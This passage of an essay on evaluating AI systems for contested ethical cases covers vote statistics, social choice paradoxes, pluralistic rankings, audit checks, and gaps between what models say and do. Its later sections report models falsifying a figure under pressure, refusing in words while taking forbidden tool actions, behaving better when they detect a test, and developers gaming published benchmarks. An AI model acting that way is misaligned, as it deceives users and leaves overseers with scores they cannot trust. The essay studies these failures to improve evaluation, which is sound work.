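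Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, found a stricter limit for tests with correct answers. If the AI judge is no more accurate than the system it is judging, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The reductions they found in practice were even smaller. Contested cases have no correct answers, but the result is still a reason to budget for more than a handful of human votes when the systems are as capable as their judge.

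### Illustrative designs for three budgets

The designs below assume a correlation of 0.4 between votes on the same case and 0.05 between one judge's votes on different cases. These figures are invented, and an evaluator should replace them with estimates from a pilot. Each case has at least two judges so that disagreement is visible. The last two columns give results that each design has an 80% chance of establishing. The table counts only human votes, though adding AI votes with a human correction could improve precision.

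| Illustrative budget | Cases × judges per case | Total judges | 95% margin of error | Smallest detectable win rate | Equivalence margin if the systems are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 votes | 100 × 2 | 20 | ±9.4 points | 63% | ±14 points |
| 1,000 votes | 500 × 2 | 40 | ±5.0 points | 57% | ±7.5 points |
| 5,000 votes | 1,000 × 5 | 200 | ±2.7 points | 54% | ±4 points |

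## Can one ranking represent judges who hold different values?

In the earlier example, judges preferred System A in 60% of comparisons. A large enough sample can show that this lead isn't luck, but two very different panels could produce it. On one panel, every judge prefers A in about 60% of cases. The other panel contains two camps. The wish camp gives most weight to what people have said they want. It makes up 60% of the judges and prefers A in 90% of cases. The checking camp wants an assistant to make sure that people still mean what they said, and it prefers A in only 15% of cases. The overall figure is the same:

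0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 15% = 60%

On both panels, A leads by 70 Elo points. But on the divided panel, A leads by 382 points in the wish camp and trails by 301 in the checking camp, so the 70-point lead describes nobody's view. It also depends on how many seats each camp has:

| Wish camp's share of the panel | System A's win rate |
|---|---|
| 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 40% | 45% |

System A wins only if the wish camp makes up more than about 47% of the panel, so the choice of judges may decide the winner. With more votes from the same panel, the result would be more precise but would still depend on who the judges are.

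Panels of judges with different values can produce the same pooled votes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six AI models. In one population, 60% of users rank the models from *a* to *f* and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. A second population has ten small groups with varied rankings. Both populations produce the same pairwise results, and so the same Bradley–Terry ranking, with *a*, *b* and *c* on top. Those three include the favourite of everyone in the second population, but they are the three that 40% of the first population like least.

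*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that evaluators cannot identify hidden types of judge from pairwise choices alone and need rankings of three or more responses. The problem is most serious when each judge votes only once or twice, as most early Arena users did. If each judge votes on many cases and the evaluator records who cast each vote, individual win rates on the divided panel will cluster around 90% and 15%, and the grouping methods described earlier can find the camps.

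### Majority rule with two systems

Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual votes into collective decisions, gives majority rule strong support when there are only two options. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that only majority rule meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out. The rule must produce a result for every possible combination of votes, treat all judges equally and treat both options equally. It must also respond to changes, so that if the vote is tied and one judge switches to A, A wins.

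An evaluator who uses another rule gives up at least one of these conditions, sometimes for a good reason. If physicians get two votes each, the rule treats voters unequally. If the hospital keeps its current assistant unless two-thirds of judges prefer the new one, the rule favours the current assistant, which may be sensible when switching is risky. If either system needs two-thirds of the votes to win, one extra vote may not break a tie.

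May's theorem covers how to count a panel's votes but not how to choose its members. If each judge votes once for the system they usually prefer, majority rule picks A when the wish camp has 60% of the seats and B when it has 40%.

### Cycles among three systems

Suppose the hospital also considers System C, which offers to help the daughter write a gentle but honest letter about the prognosis. Judges who value frankness like this response best. They like System B's suggestion least, because asking a dying man whether he wants to hear bad news reveals that there is some.

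| Camp | Share of judges | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish | 40% | A | B | C |
| Checking | 35% | B | C | A |
| Frankness | 25% | C | A | B |

Each camp's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. A beats B by 65% to 35%, B beats C by 75% to 25%, and C beats A by 60% to 40%. Whichever system the hospital chooses, most judges would prefer one of the others. The French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

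If the three camps were the same size, each system would win one of its pairings by two-thirds to one-third and lose the other by the same margin. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley–Terry model would give all three systems the same score and predict a 50% win rate for every pair. A reader would think that the judges found the systems equally good, even though two-thirds of them agreed on each pair.

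With the unequal camps in the table, the model ranks B first because B has the highest average win rate, at 55%, compared with 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C. B leads A by about 12 Elo points, although 65% of the judges prefer A to B. If the evaluator removes C, A leads B by 108 points. A hospital that never intended to buy System C could therefore choose the wrong assistant because C was in the comparison.

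### Arrow's theorem and ways around it

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can avoid every problem of this type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists his four conditions. The method must handle any set of coherent individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, not simply follow one person, and compare any two options using only people's preferences between those two. With at least three options and two voters, no method that always gives a consistent ranking can meet all four. Pairwise majority voting doesn't always give a consistent ranking, and Bradley–Terry breaks the last condition because C's presence changes the order of A and B.

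Arrow's theorem applies to methods that must handle every possible pattern of disagreement, but real panels may disagree in more orderly ways. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines several such patterns, including single-peaked preferences. In this pattern, the systems fall along a line so that each judge has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. Suppose the systems run from deference (A) through checking (B) to frankness (C). The frankness camp breaks the pattern by putting the middle option last. If it ranked C first, B second and A third, the cycle would disappear, and B would beat A by 60% to 40% and C by 75% to 25%. Dasgupta and Maskin show that for any pattern of disagreement where some voting rule can satisfy their list of conditions, which includes resistance to strategic voting, majority rule is the only one that does.

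An evaluator can also collect more than rankings. The economist Amartya Sen took Arrow's theorem to show that rankings alone contain too little information for good collective decisions. The hospital can most usefully ask each judge whether each response is acceptable. If 90% of judges accept B, but only 60% accept A and only 60% accept C, the hospital has a reason to choose B even though the majorities form a cycle.

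### Several criteria and only two systems

Comparing only two systems avoids cycles, but a related problem returns when judges consider several criteria. Suppose five judges compare the systems on honesty, kindness and respect for wishes, and each prefers the system that wins on more of the three:

| | Honesty | Kindness | Respect for wishes | Overall choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | B | B | B |
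| Judge 2 | B | A | B | B |
| Judge 3 | B | B | A | B |
| Judge 4 | A | A | A | A |
| Judge 5 | A | A | A | A |
| **Majority** | **A** | **A** | **A** | **B** |

Among five judges, system A can win every criterion by three votes to two while system B wins the overall vote by the same margin, a result called Ostrogorski's paradox. Both outcomes follow from majority rule, so the evaluator needs to decide before the vote which one will count. The overall vote lets each judge weigh the criteria, while the separate votes are more useful for explaining how the systems differ.

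Criteria can also produce cycles when three or more systems are compared. Gordienko and colleagues studied 23 language models on 57 academic subjects, treating measures such as accuracy, speed and brevity as voters. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on most measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on most, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on most. They found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. When they averaged the models' ranks instead, adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 subjects. None of the measures concerned ethics, but kindness and honesty can conflict just as accuracy and speed do.

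### AI judges have inconsistent preferences too

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested how often a single AI judge's preferences form cycles, using four sets of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of the instructions and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when all three models were about equally good, which is when evaluators most need a reliable judge.

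Some of the inconsistency came from judges favouring a response because of its position, but GPT-4-Turbo remained inconsistent on some instructions where position made no difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the position bias but increased the inconsistency. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged over all instructions and both orders, they found no cycles between whole models. Even so, when they ranked 20 models by win rate against a single baseline, only 20% kept the same rank across all baselines. Comparing every model with every other gave a more reliable ranking.

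A judge whose preferences are consistent within one run may still give a different ranking in the next. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small models decide which of two homeless households or emergency patients should have priority. They measured how many cycles each model produced within a run (such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) and how closely the rankings from separate runs matched. On all four data sets, Llama produced the fewest cycles but Qwen's rankings were the most stable, even though Qwen produced the most cycles on three of them. An evaluator should therefore measure both consistency within a run and stability across runs.

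Inconsistent choices can also come from a mixture of coherent views. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven models which of two people a runaway car should hit. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. No single ranking with random noise could explain most of the models' choices. A statistical model that allowed several rankings usually predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking.

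The same method split human judgements into three groups. In 59% of comparisons, people followed a ranking that protected children and pregnant women. In 26%, they followed one that protected law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives. The other 15% fitted neither ranking. Google's Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, which resembled only the largest group's.

But several rankings don't always mean several value systems. Chawla and colleagues also found several rankings when models compared the populations of US cities. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third of 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Such differences are persistent mistakes about a fact. An evaluator who finds a group of judges with their own ranking should read their reasons before assuming that they have different values.

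### Ranking methods from voting theory

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) replaces Elo with voting rules. It treats each task as a voter that ranks the systems, so scores on different tasks don't need a common scale. It also shows how near-copies distort Elo ratings. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the comparison, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

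One of the rules they tested, the Kemeny–Young method, picks the ranking that contradicts as few of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible. Another, maximal lotteries, gives each system a probability of winning, chosen so that voters would not on balance prefer any other system or mix of systems. Here is what each method makes of the three unequal camps:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | B, then A, then C |
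| Kemeny–Young | A, then B, then C |
| Maximal lottery | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% |

The Kemeny–Young ranking contradicts only the smallest majority, the 60% who prefer C to A. Unlike either ranking, the maximal lottery shows that no system beats all the others. A hospital could find this useful even if it didn't choose its assistant by lot.

Kemeny–Young becomes impractical with many systems because even 16 systems have about 21 trillion possible orders. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) approximates it by rating each system and adjusting the ratings to predict as many comparisons as possible. Any system that beats every other by a majority gets the top rating, which Elo does not guarantee. Across 865 sets of votes, the approximate rankings differed from the best ones on an average of 0% to 4.3% of pairs, depending on the version of the method.

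The choice of voting rule often makes little difference. Lanctot and colleagues applied their rules to 25 language models on eight tasks, and GPT-4 came first under all of them. When there are only two systems, these rules all pick the majority's favourite. They can prevent a third system or a set of near-copies from distorting the result, but the result still won't reflect the preference of the 40% of judges in the checking camp.

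### Four ways to report a divided result

The evaluator could publish **a separate score for each camp**. In the two-camp example, A would get 90% from the wish camp and 15% from the checking camp. Readers could then give more weight to the camp they agree with. But scores from small camps have wide margins of error, and the hospital still has to make a decision. Scoring by value system avoids sorting people into camps. Chang and colleagues did this in EigenBench, with separate rankings for kindness, conservatism and deep ecology, an environmental philosophy. However, someone has to write down each value system, and the cases have to be relevant to it. Few of the EigenBench questions concerned deep ecology, so judges declared many ties and the scores were less certain.

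**Claiming superiority only where all camps agree** makes the claim unusually strong, because nobody can attribute it to the choice of panel. But there may be little to report. Suppose the members of each camp always vote together. If the wish camp prefers A in 90 of 100 cases and the checking camp prefers A in 15, they can agree on at most 25 cases (15 for A and 10 for B). Adding camps cannot increase that number, and even a tiny or unreasonable camp can block a claim.

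**A weighted vote with published weights** gives the hospital an answer unless there is a tie. The weights could match each camp's share of the hospital's patients, or give both camps an equal say. Someone could choose the weights after seeing who wins, so the evaluator should fix them in advance and publish the weight at which the winner changes. Here, A wins if the wish camp has more than 47% of the weight. A reader who thinks that camp should have between 30% and 40% can conclude that B is better without choosing an exact number.

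The last option is **protection for the worst-off camp**, which means comparing the systems by how they do in the camp that likes them least. Win rates are a poor basis for this. A's lowest is 15% and B's is 10%, so A would win, but neither figure shows how bad the losing responses were. Acceptability ratings work better:

| | Wish camp finds acceptable | Checking camp finds acceptable |
|---|---|---|
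| System A | 95% of responses | 40% of responses |
| System B | 80% of responses | 90% of responses |

System B wins because neither group of judges rejects more than a fifth of its responses. This approach suits a public hospital, where patients cannot easily go elsewhere. But it ignores the size of each group, so a few judges who reject almost everything could decide the result.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a protection that does depend on a group's size. A ranking is "locally stable" if, for every *k*, no more than 1/*k* of users prefer any one excluded model to all of the top *k*. In their six-model example, 40% of users prefer *f* to all of the top three, which is more than a third, so *f* should replace one of them. In simulations based on LMArena data, the Bradley–Terry ranking sometimes broke this rule for the top four or five models, while the methods Haghtalab and colleagues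 propose never did. The simulated users differed in the kind of prompt they cared about, not in their moral views. The rule would help a hospital that wanted to offer several assistants, but if the hospital can choose only one, the rule protects nobody, because any choice satisfies it when *k* is 1.

### When a camp is mistaken or abusive

All four options give a camp some influence simply because it exists. If one camp prefers System A because it believes that bad news shortens patients' lives, the evaluator can show all the judges the evidence and ask them to vote again. If another camp prefers a system that is less honest with patients from one ethnic group, more information may not change its preference, and protecting its influence would mean protecting discrimination.

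The evaluator can set limits that no vote can override, such as a rule that any system that discriminates in this way fails. The evaluator can also remove judges who approve of plainly cruel or dishonest responses. This departs from May's condition that the rule accept every possible combination of votes, and it lets the evaluator silence dissent. The evaluator should therefore publish the limits before voting starts and should not apply them to questions on which competent people disagree. Publishing the result with and without the excluded judges lets readers see how much the exclusions changed it.

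### Who should be on the panel?

The case for using expert judges is strongest if contested cases have right answers that training helps people find. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, how well a majority of experts does depends on how often each one is right. If 11 judges each have an independent 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 75% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and adding similar judges lowers that further. Nobody can check whether experts are right more often than not on contested moral cases. Using experts is easier to defend for narrower questions, such as whether a response misstates the law or names the wrong decision-maker.

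Users know whether an assistant understood them and gave them something they could use. But a response can also affect people who never asked for it, as the daughter's request shows, so those people need their own places among the judges.

A random sample of the population has a better claim to represent the public, which matters if taxpayers fund the hospital. But it will include few members of small groups. A group that makes up 5% of the population would have about ten members on a panel of 200, and if each voted once, the margin of error for that group would be about 31 percentage points. The evaluator can recruit more people from the group to make its own score reliable, then give each of their votes less weight in the overall figure so that the group doesn't gain extra influence.

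The hospital could reserve seats for ethicists, staff, patients and relatives, decide before the vote how much each group's vote will count, and publish each group's result. Patients close to death are among the people with most at stake, but they are often too ill to take part. Bereaved relatives can describe what those patients went through, but most of them were in the daughter's position, not the father's. The hospital should also ask people with serious illnesses who are still well enough to answer.

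## How can a comparison be checked, and does it reflect what the systems do?

Even if a hospital chooses its judges carefully, their scores may reflect noise or something other than ethics. Without an answer key, the evaluator can't mark the judges' decisions right or wrong, but can still test the comparison in much the same way as a kitchen scale. Someone who doesn't know what a bag of flour weighs can add a known weight and see whether the reading rises.

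### Three checks that need no answer key

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, propose three checks for organisations that have to compare AI systems before a labelled test exists for their language or sector. They apply them to their own tool, SimpleAudit. In each scenario, one AI model, the auditor, plays the user for several turns. Another, the judge, then grades the conversation from 0 (a critical failure) to 4:

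score = 100 × sum of grades / (4 × number of scenarios)

The tool also reports the critical rate, which is the share of scenarios graded 0.

Scores should differ between systems that are known to behave differently. The team compared ordinary models with altered copies that no longer refuse harmful requests, running each ten times on eight Norwegian scenarios. They measured how well the scores separated the two with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scores higher than one of its altered copy. Random scoring would give 0.5. With the more reliable judges and auditors, AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00, so the ordinary model scored higher in at least about 89 of the 100 possible pairs of runs.

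Scores should also depend mainly on the system being tested. Variance decomposition can check this, here with partial eta-squared:

partial η² = variation due to a factor / (variation due to that factor + unexplained variation)

The result was 0.52 for the system, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These don't have to add up to 1, because each has its own denominator. The figure for the system includes the large difference between ordinary and altered models. Comparing only ordinary models is closer to choosing between two good assistants, and there the figures were 0.86, 0.73 and 0.69. The confidence intervals for system and auditor overlapped slightly in that comparison. The calculation also has no term for a judge favouring one particular system, which can reverse a ranking.

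The result of a comparison depends on the choice of auditor and judge. A very strong auditor pushed all the ordinary models towards failure, which removed most of the differences between them. The smallest judge gave a mild grade or a pass to 44% of the conversations that a much stronger model had graded as serious failures. The two largest local judges did so for about 10%.

Finally, scores should be stable when the evaluator repeats the test. For ordinary models, one run of a scenario typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, and an average of nine runs differed by 0.9. Gautam and colleagues conclude that ten runs are enough. But any ten numbers would show this ninefold fall, because leaving out one value moves the average by a ninth of that value's distance from it. The standard error is more informative. In the Norwegian comparison described below, two models' overall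 scores had standard deviations of 4.4 and 5.0 points between runs, so their ten-run averages have standard errors of about 1.5 points. A difference of less than about 4 points between those averages could be noise.

According to the paper, passing these checks shows only that an instrument responds more to the systems than to noise or its own components. It doesn't show that the scores measure safety in a Norwegian public office, and local experts still have to judge whether the scenarios capture what matters there. The same limit applies to ethics. A program that counted refusals would probably pass all three checks, but would give its highest score to a system that refused everything. Neither System A nor System B refuses the daughter's request, so a tool could pass the checks and still miss the difference between them.

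The hospital can test its judges on a known difference closer to its own question. It could run System A normally and then with an added instruction to ignore the interests of everyone except the user. Judges who don't know about the instruction should score the second version lower on cases like the daughter's. If they don't, the hospital has no reason to expect them to notice when a system neglects the father.

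Gautam and colleagues also applied the checks to Petri, Anthropic's tool for finding unexpected behaviour. One of its 38 scoring dimensions, "concerning", passed all three checks. Others failed, in some cases because they measured something unrelated to safety. This suggests the checks can rule out an unsuitable measure. The team still wants to try them on deliberately useless instruments and to compare the scores with human judgement.

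### A Norwegian procurement case

The team then used SimpleAudit as a Norwegian public agency might, to choose between two families of models that can run on the agency's own computers, Borealis and Google's Gemma 3. They tested four sizes of each on 36 scenarios, with ten runs per scenario. Size is in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns during training:

| Size | Borealis's score minus Gemma's | Borealis's critical rate minus Gemma's |
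|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 points | −2.5 points |
| 4 | +14.2 points | −23.9 points |
| 12 | +7.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 27 | +6.0 points | −7.5 points |

Borealis was safer overall on both measures, although its lead in average score at the smallest size is within the noise. But in the language category, the two families' average scores were close, and Borealis's critical rate was 2.5 to 3.8 points higher at three of the four sizes. An agency that looked at overall scores would choose Borealis, while one most worried about severe failures in the language category might choose Gemma.

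This reversal is fragile. If the category contains eight scenarios, which would fit the published percentages, the differences amount to two or three extra critical failures in 80 conversations.

Borealis's lead didn't make its conduct acceptable. Its largest version scored 43.7 out of 100, and 15.3% of its conversations were critical failures, compared with 22.8% for Gemma. The paper recommends publishing scores, differences, critical rates and uncertainty together, and naming the judge and auditor. It also treats any change to the scenarios, criteria, judge or auditor as creating a new instrument, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Zhu and Lazar made such a change when they rewrote the criteria for MoReBench.

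### Changes that should not matter, and changes that should

An evaluator can also test the systems directly without deciding which verdict is right, for example by adding a morally irrelevant detail to a case and seeing whether the verdict changes.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) adds short emotional passages, such as a description of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before moral questions. On easy questions, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would follow the moral rule by more than 30 percentage points on average. Zhu and Lazar cite this shift, but it comes from one small model. Pleasant and neutral passages also made that model do worse, so much of the effect came from adding any passage at all. Compared with neutral passages,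 unpleasant ones lowered the probability by a little over 10 points at most.

GPT-4.1, the strongest of the four models, often showed no significant effect. Letting models reason first reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and telling them to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help.

A system's ratings can also change too little when a scenario's meaning changes. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios in ways that changed their meaning. In one, someone cuts off a local elder's beard, and the researchers changed "to shame him" to "to shave him". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4, people's average rating rose from −2.9 to +0.5, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.9 to −3.8. Across all 30 scenarios, people's ratings changed by an average of 2.2 points, while the average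 changes for four models ranged from 0.4 to 1.3. The models are now several generations old, but the method can still be used on newer ones.

Together, the two kinds of change can rank systems. Suppose an evaluator takes 200 contested cases and records how often each system changes its verdict:

| | Same text again | Irrelevant detail added | Relevant fact changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4% | 14% | 40% |
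| System B | 8% | 9% | 40% |
| System that always writes the message | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first column shows how much each system varies by chance. An irrelevant detail, such as the daughter's delayed train, adds 10 points to System A's rate but only 1 point to System B's. System B is therefore more robust, and the evaluator can conclude this without judging what either system should tell the daughter.

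A system can be consistent and still behave badly, as the last row shows. A system that always writes the message never contradicts itself, but it ignores everything about the father. A callous system could even respond to relevant facts and still give a cruel answer each time. The evaluator should therefore also check whether the system's answers change in the right direction. All ten ethicists might agree that writing the message becomes more acceptable if the father repeated his wish yesterday, even though they disagree about whether it is acceptable enough.

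Someone also has to decide which details are irrelevant, and Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that this is subjective. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, models chose the same action with and without a description of the consequences in 73% to 97% of dilemmas. The lower figure isn't necessarily worse, because consequences can be a good reason to choose a different action.

### Do answers predict conduct?

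Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers about hypothetical scenarios are a poor guide to how it behaves as an agent, when software connects it to tools. They include ETHICS and EigenBench among the tests they criticise. An agent has to find the morally important facts in a long stream of files and messages, whereas questionnaires usually make them explicit. An agent can also combine many actions instead of choosing from a short list, and it responds to the results of its actions. The surrounding software also gives it memory and prompts it to plan. They concede that their evidence is preliminary.

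Their objection is weaker if the hospital's assistant can only write messages, because then its reply to a realistic request from the daughter is its conduct.

A system's statements about its values are especially weak evidence of what it does, as the self-ratings in EigenBench suggested. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced LitmusValues in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* to compare models' stated values with their choices. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two values mattered more, for every pair of 16 values. They then used Elo ratings to rank the same values by the models' choices in written dilemmas. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models put privacy 14th when asked directly and first in their choices. Stated values failed to predict choices, but with only 16 values, neither correlation differs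 significantly from zero, so the models didn't clearly do the opposite of what they said.

The choices in LitmusValues were only answers to written questions, but they carried some information about behaviour elsewhere. Across 28 models, those that gave privacy higher priority tended to do better on HarmBench, a test of whether models can be led into harmful behaviour (correlation 0.51). *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only a weak match between declared values and choices in specific situations, both in ten models and in 47 people.

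*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses each model's own judgement as the standard for its actions. In one scenario, Dana's hospital will receive a bonus if it reports an average emergency-room wait below 30 minutes. The bonus would pay for her job, but the real average is 38 minutes. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, judged as an observer that Dana should report 38 minutes, but it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs when it was put in her role.

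In 19% of such scenarios, the model usually took an action it had judged wrong, compared with 10% when the text contained no pressure to do so. Reblitz-Richardson selected the scenarios partly by how the model acted, so the 19% does not apply to scenarios in general. The confidence interval for the extra effect of pressure starts at zero, although a more sensitive measure based on the model's probabilities showed a clear effect. Some of the gap between judgment and action without pressure probably arose because the model could reason before judging but had to act immediately.

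Only two of the five models tested showed the gap. Meta and the research institute Ai2 had each trained the same base model further, and only Meta's version acted against its own judgement. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a result for one version of a model applies to another. A system may also show no gap because its standards are low. A model that rates entering 29 minutes as acceptable doesn't contradict itself by doing so.

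Dana's action was still a choice from a list, but Reblitz-Richardson describes an earlier experiment by Strakhov and Claude (2025) that gave models tools for carrying out their decisions. Across nine models, 47.6% of 351 choices differed between judging a dilemma and acting in it. The experiment recorded only one choice in each mode, so some of these differences may have been random.

Studies of plainly unsafe requests have found larger contradictions. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts and concluded that refusals in chat were a poor guide to safety with tools. In the worst case, a model took an unsafe action on 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that every model tested sometimes refused in words while carrying out the forbidden action in the same interaction. Safety instructions reduced this but didn't eliminate it. The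 paper warns that a model that never refuses would also show no such contradictions, so evaluators should count harmful actions directly.

These studies involve clear cases, whereas *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested conflicts between values. It gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks with tools, and the models' priorities differed strikingly between the two formats. In more than 60,000 runs with 14 models, priorities also changed with the software around the model, and changed more when the researchers added instructions meant to steer them. This is a further reason to test the assistant exactly as patients and families will use it.

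For the daughter's case, the evaluator could build a simulated email account and set of hospital records, then let each system act on her request. Judges would assess what each system did, including what it opened, changed and sent, as well as the message it wrote. They might still disagree about whether it should have helped.

### When a system can tell that it is being tested

A simulation can mislead if the system recognises it. Gautam and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues titled *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. If a system behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured rate of acceptable conduct is a mixture:

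measured rate = *r* × rate when it recognises a test + (1 − *r*) × rate when it doesn't

Here *r* is the share of test cases that a system recognises as tests. Suppose System A behaves acceptably 98% of the time when it recognises a test and 90% of the time otherwise, while System B behaves acceptably 94% of the time in both situations. If System A recognises every test case (*r* = 1), it will score 4 percentage points higher than System B on the test but do 4 points worse with real families. If it recognises half of them (*r* = 0.5), the two systems will appear equal on the test.

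The three checks would not reveal this problem. System A's good behaviour in tests could be stable and distinctive, and repeating the test would only make the misleading result more precise. SimpleAudit has no countermeasures against test awareness. Petri 2.0 has some, but Gautam and colleagues turned them off for their comparison. They leave open whether test awareness matters for the relatively small models they studied.

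More realistic cases should be harder to recognise as tests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young contrast a short question about whether an AI system would copy itself to avoid replacement with the emails an office agent might actually receive. The news that the agent will be replaced is in one of those emails, while others cover lunch plans and a fire-safety policy. The daughter's request could likewise come in the middle of a long conversation that includes spelling mistakes and questions about visiting hours.

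The evaluator can also run each case with and without a statement that it is a test. If a system behaves better with the statement, it adjusts its conduct in response to signs of testing. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the system may have recognised both versions as tests. After the hospital starts using the assistant, the evaluator can also compare the test results with a sample of real conversations. If conduct is worse in real use on similar requests, the test score was too high, whether or not test awareness was the reason.

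### When a published comparison becomes a target

Once a comparison influences sales or reputation, developers have a reason to improve their scores. They can train a system on the published cases, or test many versions and release the one that scores best. Training on realistic cases may also improve how a system treats families, but the comparison becomes misleading when the score improves more than the conduct it is meant to measure.

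Reblitz-Richardson suggests using the gap between judgement and action as a training target. A developer could close that gap by training a model to act on its judgement, but also by training it to judge more leniently. If the second model learned to rate entering 29 minutes as acceptable, its score would improve while its conduct stayed the same.

Held-out cases, which the evaluator keeps secret, can reveal whether a good score depends on familiar material. The evaluator writes all the cases in the same way and randomly chooses which to publish. Suppose that these are the shares of acceptable responses:

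| | Published cases | Held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 88% | 76% |
| System B | 82% | 80% |

If the held-out cases were simply harder, both systems' scores should fall by a similar amount. System A's score falls by 12 points and System B's by 2, which suggests that System A's developer trained on the published cases or close copies. With 500 cases in each set, and assuming all results are independent, the difference between the drops would be statistically significant, but System B's 4-point lead on the held-out cases would not be. The evaluator could therefore reject System A's apparent lead but could not say which system was better.

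Schröder and colleagues found a much larger drop. The four models' ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. The original scenarios may have been in the models' training data. That may explain only part of the drop, though, because the reworded scenarios were also stranger, and the researchers had written them to expose insensitivity to meaning.

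Secrecy makes a comparison harder for others to check. Gautam and colleagues publish their scenarios so that anyone can repeat an audit or challenge it with a stronger auditor, but developers can also train on those scenarios. An evaluator could publish the method and some sample cases at the start, then release the held-out cases after using them and write new ones for the next round.

Held-out cases also lose their value with use. If a system runs on its developer's servers, testing it sends the cases there, so the evaluator needs either a copy of the system to run locally or an agreement that the developer won't keep the data. Even without seeing the cases, a developer can use its scores to choose between versions, so the limit on private versions that critics proposed for Arena would help here too.

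New cases won't help if a developer has trained its system to please the judges, as can happen with Arena's voters. The evaluator then also needs new judges and criteria, and can ask families who have used the assistant whether it treated them well.
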